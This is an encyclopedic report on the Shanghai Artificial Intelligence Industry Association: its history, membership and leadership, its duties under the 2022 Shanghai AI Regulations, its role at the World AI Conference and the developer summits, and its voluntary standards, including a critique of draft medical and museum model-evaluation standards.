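# The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association: its role in the World AI Conference, its standards and its self-regulation pledges

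## What the association is and how it is tied to the city government

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (上海市人工智能行业协会, or SAIA in English) is a non-profit trade body for companies and other organisations that make or use artificial intelligence in Shanghai. It was inaugurated on 11 July 2020 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a conference and trade fair held in the city every year since 2018. Membership is voluntary. The association helps to run WAIC, writes voluntary technical standards, and issues pledges and reports on AI ethics and safety. It works under the guidance of the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (the economic commission), the city department in charge of the AI industry.

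In Chinese law an industry association is a "social organisation", a membership body that registers with the civil affairs authorities. It cannot license or fine companies. Companies use it to put requests to officials, find customers and agree on common technical rules. Officials use it to gather figures, spread policy and get firms to act on matters that no law covers yet. The usual Chinese phrase for this position is "bridge and link". Wu Jianxiong, chairman of the state-owned electronics group INESA, used the phrase in July 2019 to describe an older Shanghai AI alliance that he headed. The association's own history starts with that alliance.

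### From an alliance to an association

The city government proposed a single body for Shanghai's AI companies in a 2018 policy on the "high-quality development" of AI, which called for an AI development alliance, according to *上海仪电发起成立上海人工智能发展联盟*, the Shanghai state-assets regulator's notice of the launch. INESA took the lead, and 22 founders announced the Shanghai AI Development Alliance on 25 April 2019. Half of them came from outside the AI business proper. They were INESA, the carmaker SAIC, Shanghai Electric, a bank, a broker, an insurer, two developers of industrial parks and three telecoms operators, most of them under state control. The other half included Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek, SenseTime, Microsoft's research arm in Shanghai and the Swiss engineering firm ABB. Shine's *Industrial AI alliance debuts in Shanghai* identified this spread of industries as what set the alliance apart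 from other technology groupings. The mix was meant to bring sellers of AI together with likely buyers, which the official who ran the economic commission's AI unit called "resources matchmaking" in He (2019), *Shanghai forms alliance for AI advantage*.

The economic commission was closely involved throughout. Its own report of the launch, *Shanghai focuses on building an AI innovation ecosystem and a new platform* (2019), says the companies founded the alliance under the commission's guidance. A month later, the commission's head and its chief engineer attended the alliance's first chairmen's meeting. According to the commission's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance held the first chairmen meeting* (2019), they wanted the alliance to represent the industry, strengthen its norms, research standards and ethics, and suggest improvements to the city's AI policy. These tasks make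 up most of the role that city law later gave to an AI industry association.

The alliance formally began work on 2 July 2019, when its council first met. It then had 55 organisations on the council and more than a hundred members, as the state-assets regulator reported in *上海人工智能发展联盟揭牌成立*. By the end of August it had set up committees for finance, medicine and education and was awarding prizes at that year's WAIC, according to the regulator's *AI Gala点亮黄浦江畔，全球人工智能精英汇聚上海滩！*.

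The association followed within a year. Ten companies, again including INESA, initiated it in early 2020, and it was founded that July at the closing ceremony of WAIC, with city leaders present. This is the association's own account, from a short profile on the *Sponsors* page of the 2021 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The profile does not name the other nine companies.

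The association probably replaced the alliance. INESA helped to start both, the economic commission guided both, and in 2019 officials abbreviated the alliance's name as "SAIA", which the association now uses. The association later had its own committees for finance and medicine and its own part in WAIC. The economic commission's AI plan for 2021–25, *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021), includes the association but not the alliance in its list of industry bodies formed by 2020.

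But the alliance still exists officially in some form. The city's current guide for foreign investors lists both the association and the alliance, which is now abbreviated SAA. The guide's AI pages, the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give results for 2025. The association's published profiles mention no predecessor or merger, so the two are best treated as separate bodies, with the association doing the work the alliance was set up to do. However, an entry in an investment guide is weak evidence that the alliance is still active.

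### Members, committees and officers

The fullest description of the membership again comes from the association itself, on the *Partners* page of a Fudan University research centre. The members it names fall roughly into three groups. The first is big technology companies, such as Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The second is specialist AI firms, such as SenseTime and iFlytek, along with smaller companies in chips, robots, autonomous driving and virtual reality. The third is organisations that mainly buy or host AI, namely Bank of China, the hospital manager Shenkang, and Shanghai Electric. The association calls this third group "scene units", because Chinese policy uses "scene" to mean a real setting in which a company can try out its product.

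Having customers as members matters for any work the association does on standards or conduct. A hospital group or a bank has its own reasons to want tested AI products, and it can refuse to buy untested ones. An association made up only of developers would lack that pressure. The profile has no information on whether the buyers use their seats to apply it.

The profile is undated and gives no membership total. The July 2019 figure of more than a hundred members is for the alliance, so it cannot be used as the association's total.

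The association has four specialised committees, for the metaverse, financial AI, medical AI and intelligent robots, and two working committees, for standards and for talent. At the time of the profile it was preparing three more, on intelligent transport, intelligent terminals and AI in education. Judging by their titles, none of the nine is dedicated to safety or ethics, although the association claims credit in the same profile for initiatives and reports on law, ethics and safety.

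The secretariat, the association's permanent office, appears to hold day-to-day power. The clearest evidence is the association's rules for its own voluntary standards, published under the name 上海市人工智能行业协会. The secretariat plans the standards, manages the drafting and checks the results, and the secretary-general gives final approval. Outside experts and member representatives review the drafts, but the procedure does not include a vote by the whole membership or an elected council. The rules also refer to an association charter, which would probably explain how members choose their leaders.

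The association's secretary-general, Zhong Junhao, holds the same office in the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee, the expert body for the city's official AI standards. He also chairs a research institute for metaverse technology, according to the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's *Speaker of Round-Table I* (2025). He was still the association's secretary-general in late March 2026, when *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association* (gmt8press, 2026) relayed his interview with the newspaper *Securities Times*. One person therefore runs the offices of both a companies' association that issues voluntary standards and a committee that works under a government regulator. This saves effort and gives the association's members easier access to the people who prepare official rules, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a given proposal comes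 from the association or the committee.

Another officer, deputy secretary-general Xu Qi, presented the upcoming WAIC to Chinese and foreign journalists on 14 July 2026 at an event hosted by the city government's information office, as Liu (2026) reported in *世界人工智能大会即将开启 上海“先导产业”加速寻找确定性*.

Funding is the least documented aspect of the association. Neither of its two profiles contains a budget or a breakdown of income, so it is not possible to say how much comes from members' dues, sponsors or work for the city. The association may not have been short of money early on, since in 2021 it appeared as the only "diamond" sponsor of IJCAI, a tier above Baidu, Huawei and Sony. It also carries out work for government, which it says includes analysing the industry's performance and helping to attract investment. One example is *AI Pioneer*, a casebook on AI in small firms, which the association compiled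 with two city bodies for small business under the economic commission's guidance.

### What the 2022 Regulations ask of it

Until 2022 the association's tasks rested on policy documents and the wishes of officials. The *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* then gave them a basis in law. The standing committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted the regulations on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October. They focus on growth, and most of their 72 articles deal with computing power, data, talent, finance and the use of AI in the economy and in city services. One chapter of seven articles covers governance and security.

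Under Article 6, the economic commission, which guides the association, also oversees the AI sector and is responsible for planning, coordinating and promoting its development. The market regulator handles standards, testing and certification, and the cyberspace department handles network security and online content.

Article 8 concerns "the AI business association" and other AI-related business organisations. The Chinese text, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), uses the generic term for an AI industry association (人工智能行业协会), which is also the last part of the Shanghai association's full name. The text never gives that full name, but the drafters very likely had a particular body in mind. Legally, the tasks still fall on every organisation of this kind. Articles 16, 49 and 50 add more tasks, some worded much more strongly than others.

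| Article | Task for business organisations | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Protect members' lawful interests, promote research and cooperation, strengthen self-regulation, compile statistics, write standards and norms | The organisations "shall" (应当) do it |
| 16 | Draw up a catalogue of recommended algorithm models, to make trading in models less risky | The economic commission guides them in doing it |
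| 16 | Write guidelines for joint work on algorithms and improve the sharing of profits from trade in models | The city "encourages" (鼓励) it |
| 49 | Write methods for judging how well AI applications work | City departments "shall" organise the work |
| 50 | Write guidelines for valuing AI assets such as computing power, models and data sets | Pudong, the city's pilot district, is to push (推动) for it |

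Only Article 8 puts a duty directly on the association. Article 49 requires city departments to get organisations like the association to write evaluation methods, so the departments would be at fault if none appeared. Of the items in the table, Article 49 has the most potential for safety because it also requires the departments to explore ways of assessing the wider social impact of AI products, though "explore" is a weak verb in Chinese legislation, as it is in English. The official English translation slightly weakens Article 50 by using "encourage" for a firmer Chinese verb that means pushing something forward.

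Article 8 of the 2022 Regulations requires an association to "strengthen self-regulation of the sector", but the Regulations leave open what rules it should adopt, which companies those rules should cover, and how to tell whether self-regulation has become stronger. They contain no chapter on legal liability, so an association that did nothing would face no penalty under them. They also do not require any company to join an association, follow its norms or show it a model. Article 16 encourages developers of models that affect the public interest to send evaluation reports to the economic commission and other departments, but gives associations no role in this process.

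The government also keeps the stronger tools. City departments carry out security inspections under Article 64. Article 65 provides for a list of high-risk products and compliance reviews of them, and leaves the procedure to the city government. Article 66 assigns even the drafting of ethical guidelines to a separate committee of experts, which is also to guide business organisations in their research on ethics.

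Self-regulation was a government project before it became a statutory task. In the plan for 2021–25, the economic commission undertook to promote self-discipline in the industry, set up a mechanism for the industry to supervise itself, and write rules of conduct for people who work in AI. It planned to rely on associations and alliances to spread standards and keep competition orderly. The association says on the Fudan University page that it helped bring about the 2022 Regulations. This is plausible given how close it is to the responsible department, but the only source for the claim is the association itself.

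### One body among several

The association was not Shanghai's only AI association in 2021, although its profile for IJCAI that year called it "the only social organization that represents the Shanghai artificial intelligence industry". The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association (SAITA) was founded in July 2019, the same month in which the alliance formally began. Its parent department is the city's Science and Technology Commission. The Minhang District Government's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association* (2023) reports that SAITA had 13 founding organisations and, at the end of 2022, 317 members. SAITA also has a standards committee. One of its founders, First Pacific Technology Group, also helped to found the alliance.

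It looks as though two city departments each backed an AI body in the same summer, and the economic commission's side formed the association a year later. The commission's plan for 2021–25 names the association but not SAITA. The investment guide from the Shanghai Municipal People's Government, which has no reason to favor one department, lists the association, SAITA and the alliance together and ends the list with "etc."

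Of the three associations, this is the one whose name matches the wording of Article 8, and the department that guides it is the one Article 6 puts in charge of the sector. These ties may give it better access to the city government than its rivals have, but they do not give it a monopoly. A company that disliked its rules could leave and still belong to SAITA, or to no association, without breaking the 2022 Regulations.

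## What the association does for the World AI Conference

The association's tie to the economic commission matters a good deal at the World AI Conference, because the commission's officials do much of the planning. National ministries and the city government host the event, an organizing committee plans it, and a state-owned exhibition group runs it and sells the stands. The association describes itself as the conference's secretariat. It is not on the official lists of hosts, but it organizes a sister event for software developers.

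### Hosts, committee and contractor

Several ministries and the Shanghai government founded WAIC in 2018, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. China Daily's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021) lists eight hosts: the national planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the Academy of Sciences, the Academy of Engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the Shanghai government. Shanghai Maritime University's briefing *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍* lists the same eight for 2023. In 2025 there were ten, according to Huanqiu (2025). The foreign ministry, the education ministry and the regulator of central state-owned companies had joined, and the Academy of Engineering had left. The lists for 2021, 2023 and 2025 include no companies or trade associations.

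The foreign ministry's arrival probably reflects a change in WAIC's purpose. Since 2024 the conference has run alongside a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which brings in diplomats and heads of government. Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech in 2026, and the guests included the UN secretary-general and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. A city trade association has little influence over such a programme.

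An Organizing Committee with its own office plans the conference, and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization seems to run that office. The commission's *The summary meeting of World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2021* (2022) describes a meeting in February 2022 at which a vice mayor launched preparations for that year's conference and the commission's chairman, Wu Jincheng, reported on the previous one on the office's behalf. The office also delegates parts of the programme. In 2021, for example, it hosted a forum for the presidents of academic associations, which Tongji University organized (Huang, 2021, *Tongji University organizes the AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents*).

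Donghao Lansheng, a state-owned Shanghai group, does the conference's commercial work. The *2024 年年度报告* (2025) of its exhibition company, 东浩兰生会展集团, lists WAIC 2024 among the events the company hosted or carried out that year. The company earns money on events from stands, tickets, advertising, sponsorship and commissions on services. Since 2025 the group has also had a company that operates WAIC, Weike Yinli (威客引力), which planned year-round services, a membership scheme, an online magazine and a series of investment events. These plans are similar to the association's own work of connecting AI companies with customers and investors, so the two organisations may end up competing for the same firms.

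Weike Yinli also sells access to official forums. The Shanghai University of Finance and Economics budgeted 405,000 yuan to take part in WAIC 2026 through a package of forum cooperation, publicity and live-streaming. In a June 2026 procurement opinion, Zhou Ximin of the Shanghai Supercomputer Center advised that the university could buy the package only from Weike Yinli, because the company held the authorization to carry out WAIC's organizing work.

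The World AI Conference (WAIC) exhibition grew from 142 companies on 5,000 square metres in 2018 to 324 companies on 40,000 square metres in 2021, according to WAIC's official report on the 2021 conference. In 2024, more than 500 companies exhibited and over 300,000 people came, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported that the 2026 conference drew more than 1,100 companies and held nearly 160 forums. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported over 400,000 visitors.

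Most exhibitors at the conference come from outside Shanghai. In 2021, 136 of the 324 were Shanghai companies, and more than half of the roughly 800 expected in 2025 were from elsewhere in China or abroad, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2025 to showcase global AI innovation in Shanghai* (2025). The association would therefore represent a minority of exhibitors even if every local one were a member.

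### The claim to be the secretariat

The association's fullest statement about WAIC is in its profile on the Fudan University page. It says that as "the Secretariat" it takes part in the overall planning and coordination of the conference, and that it concentrates on the closing ceremony, international relations, competitions and awards, and talent.

A secretariat is normally the permanent staff that prepares a committee's decisions and carries them out. At WAIC, this staff is officially called the Organizing Committee Office. The office signed the report on the 2021 conference, and its text does not mention the association. The commission's account of the February 2022 meeting also does not mention the association, though it names Donghao Lansheng and Shanghai TV among the organizers.

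The claim may still be true in practice. The economic commission guides the association and seems to run the office, so it could easily use the association's staff for the office's work. The association's deputy secretary-general also gave a press briefing before the 2026 conference, which the city is unlikely to have left to an outsider. The 2019 alliance had a similar brief. The economic commission reported at the time that members discussed how to support the running of WAIC at the alliance's first chairmen's meeting. If this reading is right, the association works for the conference but has no formal say in it. However, the profile is undated, and no organizer list for any year confirms the title.

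Awards are the easiest of the four tasks to check. In 2019 the alliance hosted a gala at WAIC and handed certificates to the winners of the Super AI Leader (SAIL) Award, the conference's top prize, according to the state-assets regulator. The award's 2025 brochure listed the WAIC committee as host and Donghao Lansheng's exhibition arm as organizer, and did not mention the association. A review panel screens the entries, which then go through two rounds of evaluation and a final.

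The association could still have a part in the conference's many other contests. In 2021 these included an algorithm competition with 2,319 entrants, a contest for innovative projects with 228 entries from more than ten countries, and a prize for young researchers' papers. The official report does not identify who ran each one.

The closing ceremony would suit a trade body, since much of it consists of business deals. The 2026 ceremony included the signing of agreements on 32 AI projects in Shanghai, with a total investment of more than 40.9 billion yuan. An association can help find companies for such deals and bring them into talks. Again, the only evidence that the association works on the ceremony is its own profile.

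### The developer and academic conferences

The association's role is much clearer at the Global Developer Conference, which grew out of WAIC and is held at a different time of year. The association announced the March 2024 edition, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *2024 Global Developer Conference coming to Shanghai* (2024) called "an important section of WAIC". The event had 10,000 square metres of exhibition space in Xuhui, a district with many of the city's AI companies.

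Xinhua's *Shanghai to host 2025 Global Developer Conference* (2025) named the association as the organizer of the February 2025 conference. About 100 developer communities were due to attend, including those of Hugging Face, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, along with the team from DeepSeek. The association's Zhong Junhao said the conference would take place twice a year from then on.

This edition also offers some outside support for the association's claim that it works on talent. The programme included a recruitment drive, which collected companies' job openings and posted them on hiring platforms over 30 days, and an exhibition where employers could set up booths. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's Global Developer Conference to offer job opportunities* (2025) describes both and names the association as the conference's host.

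In 2026 the event took place in March as the Global Developer Pioneers Summit, and official accounts differ on who ran it. In February the city announced that WAIC's Organizing Committee, the economic commission and the Xuhui government were organizing it "in collaboration with" the association (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global AI developer summit* (2026)). In March, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to boost AI innovation at developer summit* (2026) listed the association as host and the same three bodies as only guiding the summit. Miao (2026), in *Shanghai to Host Global Developer Pioneers Summit at End of March*, also named the association as host. The later account is probably more accurate, with the association organizing the summit and the government bodies giving it official backing.

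The advertised highlights in 2026 were a competition for start-up founders, a hackathon, more than 50 workshops and roadshows for WAIC projects. They are about building AI products and bringing them to market, and none is about safety.

The association has a smaller part in WAIC Academic (WAICA), a research conference that met for the first time on 18 July 2026. WAICA's website lists three hosts: its own committee, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Computer Federation. The call for papers, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAICA 2026 calls for papers from AI researchers worldwide* (2026), names WAIC's Organizing Committee instead of WAICA's. The association is one of five supporters, alongside Donghao Lansheng and three public or research bodies, and nothing connects it with choosing the papers. The computer scientist Andrew Chi-Chih Yao chaired the conference,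 which accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions after double-blind peer review, as China Daily's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global* (2026) reported.

"Co-organizer" is therefore a fair description of the association at the developer conference, and goes beyond the evidence for the rest of WAIC.

| Event | Year | The association's place |
|---|---|---|
| WAIC, main conference | 2021, 2023, 2025 | Not among the hosts |
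| SAIL Award | 2025 | Neither host nor organizer |
| Developer conference | 2024 | Announced the event |
| Developer conference | 2025 | Organizer |
| Developer summit | March 2026 | Host in two accounts, collaborator in a third |
| WAIC Academic | 2026 | One of five supporters |

### Who issued the governance texts

Chinese officials and institutions also publish documents at WAIC on how to govern AI. Some, such as the 2024 guidelines on humanoid robots and a national industry alliance's safety commitments, are meant for companies, but the best-known ones are meant for governments.

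Several texts came out before 2024. *AI加速键* (上海市人工智能行业协会, 2021), a casebook that the association led under the economic commission's guidance, mentions a Shanghai initiative on the safe development of AI, guidelines on AI safety and the rule of law, and a "blue book" on AI law around the world. WAIC's report on 2021 adds a white paper on trustworthy AI, an open-data agreement, and a plan for social experiments with AI in Shanghai. Neither publication identifies who wrote these texts.

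In its Fudan profile, the association takes credit for initiatives and reports that may be some of the same documents. But it did not claim them in its own casebook, where it had a good opportunity to do so. The passage that lists them opens with two expert committees, one on AI governance and one on the safety of the AI industry, which are at least as likely as the association to have written them. The association did not exist before July 2020, so it cannot have issued anything at the first two conferences. The alliance did not exist in 2018, and no source names it as an author of a WAIC initiative.

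The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* followed in July 2024. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced it at the opening ceremony, according to New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024). The declaration calls on countries to share AI research and resources, set up testing based on risk levels, and give developing countries a stronger voice, with the United Nations as the main channel. It has no enforcement mechanism and ends with the hope of "positive responses" from governments and industry.

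The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published in full, contains two passages relevant to bodies like the association. One encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", based on national laws, risk testing and ethical review. The other includes "social organizations", the association's legal category, among those who should help develop AI governance. So the declaration supports the kind of work that Shanghai's 2022 Regulations already required of an AI industry association, but makes it secondary to government rules. It does not name the association, and no account of its release mentions the association taking part in the drafting.

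A year later, at WAIC 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry released the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Huanqiu attributes the plan to the ministry alone and says it presents international cooperation as the only way to a digital future that is inclusive, open, fair, safe and reliable for everyone. The conference also released an initiative on international cooperation in open-source AI, for which Huanqiu names no author. The association is more likely to have helped write a text like that than a foreign ministry plan, but there is no evidence that it helped write either.

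At the same conference, the Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organization and said it was considering Shanghai for the headquarters, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *2025 World AI Conference* (2025). On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It was set up with its headquarters in Shanghai so that members could work together on AI innovation, development and governance.

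Sixth Tone and the Shanghai Municipal Government both describe the agreement as one between countries, and neither mentions the association, which had no known part in the negotiations. Because the new organization has its headquarters in Shanghai, it may well want local partners for training or events, and the association would be an obvious candidate.

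## How the association makes AI standards

The association has much more control over its technical standards, which it publishes under its own name. These are group standards, which associations and similar bodies issue and companies are free to adopt or ignore. China has four other kinds of standard. The national standards administration approves national standards, central government departments approve sectoral ones, and Shanghai's market regulator approves local ones, according to the regulator's funding guide, *2026年度上海市标准化推进专项资金项目申请指南* (2026). Companies write enterprise standards for their own use.

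Under the association's rules, its standards may fill gaps left by national, sectoral and local standards, set stricter requirements than those standards do, or give guidance. They must comply with the law and any compulsory standard.

### From proposal to publication

Anyone inside or outside the association can propose a standard. The proposer submits a first draft, a funding plan and a form on which to list at least three supporting organizations. The association can also start a project itself. Since proposers normally have to plan the funding, a subject probably has a better chance if a company or institute will pay for it.

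| Step | Who acts | Requirement or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Project review | Secretariat, with member representatives and experts | Within one month after applications close |
| Drafting | At least two organizations, normally with up to three people each | Normally 12 months, or 6 on the fast track |
| Public comment | Secretariat | Normally at least 30 days |
| Expert review | Secretariat, with committee members and industry experts | Within one month of submission; three-quarters of the panel in favour |
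| Final check | A group chosen by the secretariat, then the secretariat itself | Group's check within one month of submission |
| Approval | Secretary-general | No time limit |
| Re-examination | Secretariat | Normally within three years |

After the project review, the secretariat announces the project, and drafting goes ahead if nobody objects. The drafters must later list the public comments in a table and give reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. At re-examination, the association keeps, revises or withdraws the standard.

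Revision can come much sooner than three years. The association issued its guidelines on data for "embodied intelligence" (AI that controls robots and other physical machines) in November 2024. By early March 2025 the drafters had applied to revise them because some indicators and content were missing and the industry had advanced, according to the drafting note for the revision.

The association's rules set conflicting time limits for drafting standards. They allow 12 months plus a six-month extension, but the same article also requires the cancellation of any project still unpublished after 12 months. A later article allows the association to cancel a project, after consultation, if it is unfinished after two years. The limits are consistent if automatic cancellation applies only to fast-track projects, which have a maximum of 12 months including a six-month extension. The wording does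 not make clear whether this is the intended meaning, and the association has the right to interpret its own rules.

The national platform for group standards has two versions of the association's rules for making standards, both undated and marked "trial". The chair of the association's council gives final approval in the version that uses the code T/SAIA, while the secretary-general, who heads the permanent office, gives it in the version that uses T/SAIAS. Only the T/SAIAS version has an article on what the standards may cover. Every issued standard that can be traced has a T/SAIAS number, so that version is almost certainly the one in force. If it is also the later version, the association has moved final approval from the chair to the secretary-general.

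### The draft tests for medical models

In November 2025 the association asked for comments on a draft standard for testing medical "large models", systems like those behind chatbots but adapted for medicine. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center proposed the standard and led the drafting, according to the drafting note. The note also names four hospitals (Zhongshan, Ruijin, Shanghai Ninth People's and Guangdong Provincial People's) and three companies (iFlytek's medical arm, Ant Group and the Shanghai firm Kupasi) as drafters. The list in the draft itself differs slightly, as it includes Shanghai's proton and heavy-ion hospital but not Ant Group. Both lists are open-ended, so they may not name every drafter.

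The group formed in November 2024 and met in June 2025 to approve the project. By September it had worked through more than 120 internal comments. There were no major disagreements, according to the note.

The cover of the draft has an issue date of 6 July 2025 and a start date of 1 August, months before the association posted it. These cannot be the real dates, since the drafters were still meeting in September and the standard's number is still "XXX". They are probably placeholders from an earlier timetable. When the association posted a draft on humanoid robots on 10 January 2025, its cover also already had an issue date, 21 January.

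The medical draft covers five areas: usefulness in medical tasks, performance in service, safety, basic abilities such as reading text and scans, and the quality of the supplier's service. It groups the medical tasks by user. Hospital staff might use a model to suggest diagnoses and treatments or to write and check patient records. Patients might use one to find the right department, ask about medicines or get advice during recovery.

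A test of diagnosis works as follows. The testers build a data set of cases with known answers, which should contain at least 200 samples. They run the model on the cases, using a script if the developer offers a programming interface and the ordinary website or app if not. Software then compares the model's answers with the correct ones and calculates an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's positive findings that are correct, and R is the share of real positives that it finds. A model that misses many cases gets a low score even if the few it reports are right.

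Open-ended answers need judgment. Experts can score them directly, and the draft asks for close agreement between the experts (a kappa coefficient of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). Alternatively, experts or another AI model can compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The testers turn these results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result is:

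E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's expected result, and K sets the size of the change. A model rated 400 points above its rival has an expected result of about 0.91, so its rating rises little after a win and falls a lot after a loss. The ratings only rank models against each other, so a hospital cannot tell from them whether even the best model is good enough to use.

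The draft sets no pass mark for any of the medical tasks it scores, so a developer could truthfully say it had tested its model under the standard, whatever the score. The draft's sample scoring sheet is also lenient, giving 6 out of 8 to an answer that contains errors.

Most of the tests in the safety chapter are document reviews, which can show that a company has a procedure but not that the procedure works. For hardware, software, data security, model security and service security, testers read manuals, management rules and similar documents, and pass the product if these meet the requirements.

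Two of the safety tests do examine what the model does. In one, testers mix dangerous questions with safe ones and measure how often the model correctly tells them apart. The dangerous questions cover topics ranging from political sensitivity and discrimination to physical and mental health. The test produces a single accuracy figure, which can mislead. If one question in ten is dangerous, a model that flags none of them still scores 90%. The draft does not specify the proportion of dangerous questions or require a separate count of those the model misses.

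The other test checks whether the model avoids dangerous or false answers. Its result is again a ranking, so the safest model in a weak group would come first. Elsewhere, the draft includes a robustness test in which people score the model's answers to misleading, noisy or faulty inputs. This tests the model's behaviour, whereas the fairness check relies on company documents and operating records.

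The drafters planned to finish in February 2026, but there is no sign of an issued version. If the 12-month limit applies and runs from the project's approval in June 2025, the project has lapsed. Under the two-year limit, it could still go ahead.

### A stricter rule for museum models

A February 2026 draft on evaluating AI models for museums gives "safety and value alignment" 30% of the total score. A model that scores below 80 out of 100 in this category gets grade E, "prohibited", however well it does elsewhere.

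In the draft, safety mostly means privacy, copyright, legal compliance and record-keeping, and value alignment means respectful and accurate treatment of cultural heritage. The draft does not give weights for these items or the questions testers should ask, so two testers could score the same model differently. The grades also have a gap, because a model with 88 points overall and 85 for safety misses grade A, which requires 90 for safety, but its total is too high for grade B. The standard is voluntary, so its "prohibited" label has no legal force, and a museum could still use a model that receives it.

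The space for the drafters' names is blank in the draft, so readers cannot tell who set the threshold of 80. The medical draft at least lists the organizations behind it.

### What the association has published

The association numbers its standards in order of publication. Its standard on cloud platforms, issued on 12 November 2025, is number 37, so the association had probably issued at least 37 standards by then. The subjects of seven of them are known.

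| Number | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| T/SAIAS 015-2024 | Building data collections in general | Data |
| T/SAIAS 018-2024 | Data for embodied intelligence | Data |
| T/SAIAS 029-2025 | Data for higher education | Data |
| T/SAIAS 030-2025 | Data for music | Data |
| T/SAIAS 031-2025 | Data for scientific research | Data |
| T/SAIAS 032-2025 | Data for planning and natural resources | Data |
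| T/SAIAS 037-2025 | Evaluating cloud platforms for AI computing | Computing |

Six of the seven standards whose subjects are known are guidelines for building a "corpus", a collection of data for training AI models. None of the seven is mainly about safety, though a data standard may well contain rules on privacy or security. The subjects of about 30 other standards are unknown, and some of those could be about safety.

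In November 2025, the association posted two drafts on testing, in addition to its medical and museum drafts. One covers proposed methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and the other covers proposed methods for evaluating data for embodied intelligence.

### What city law adds

Article 8 of the 2022 Regulations gives AI associations the general task of writing standards. Under Article 37, the city's market regulator and economic commission are to guide companies and industry bodies in preparing enterprise and group standards early. The article also allows a standard to carry an "AI Shanghai Standard" mark if it is advanced by both Chinese and international measures, its owner applies, and a third party evaluates it. There is no evidence that any of the association's standards has the mark.

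The mark could give an association a reason to write a better standard, and the third-party evaluation would add an outside check. But the mark rewards a standard for being "advanced", which is different from being safe.

Under Article 42, the two departments are to encourage industry bodies to write standards for grading the intelligence of robots and testing their safety in use. The association's closest known work is its January 2025 draft on humanoid robots, which sets common codes for reporting a robot's status. These codes could help an operator notice a fault, but they do not test whether the robot is safe around people. The association's other known robot projects are about data.

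Article 37 also gives a role to the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee, which works on the city's official local standards. According to the economic commission's *The first plenary meeting of the first session of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the committee held its first full meeting on 27 August 2021, with 46 member representatives and Zhang Ying, a vice-chair of the commission, as its chairman. The members approved a plan for local AI standards.

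The association says in its Fudan profile that it set up and runs the city's local standardization committees and built China's first local system of AI standards. Its secretary-general is also the committee's secretary-general, which supports the claim that it runs the committee, but the claim that its standards system was China's first has no independent support.

### When companies write their own tests

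According to the drafting note, the companies in the group drafting the medical standard develop or use medical models, so some of them may later take tests they helped write. Part of the draft also comes from the Innovation Center's own evaluation system, so the center's rivals would have to compete on tests it designed.

It makes sense to involve developers because they know how their models fail and which tests are practical. Four of the eight drafters named in the note are hospitals, which have an interest in hard tests because a bad model would harm them and their patients. Their involvement makes it less likely that the companies wrote the draft to suit themselves.

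Even so, the draft lets a company that tests its own model build its own data set, and does not require it to check whether the model saw the questions in training. The company could get a high score by choosing questions familiar to the model. An independent tester with a secret set of questions would be a better safeguard than any change to the scoring formulas.

The association's procedure provides some checks. Outsiders can object to a project and comment on a draft, and a standard fails if more than a quarter of the review panel's members do not vote in favour. The review form records each panel member's employer and the number of votes on each side.

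The rules do not bar a drafter's colleague from the panel, set a minimum panel size, or require the association to publish the comments and votes. The secretariat organizes the panel and either chairs it or appoints the chair. In the medical project, the drafting group itself organized the June 2025 approval meeting, and representatives of the drafting organizations attended. The experts there all agreed, but it is unclear from the note whether any came from outside the group.

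### What could make a standard count

Companies have more reason to follow a voluntary standard when someone with power over them asks for it. A hospital could require the medical tests in a purchase contract and set its own pass marks. The city could also require standards through its lists of recommended suppliers. For instance, the economic commission's *关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知* (2025) requires suppliers of computing power to use centres that meet the city's own guideline. No contract or supplier list is known to require one of the association's standards.

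The association's rules require anyone who offers training, testing or certification under its standards to get its permission first. This could keep out careless testers, but it also gives the association control over who may check its members' products. There is no evidence that it has authorized a certification scheme.

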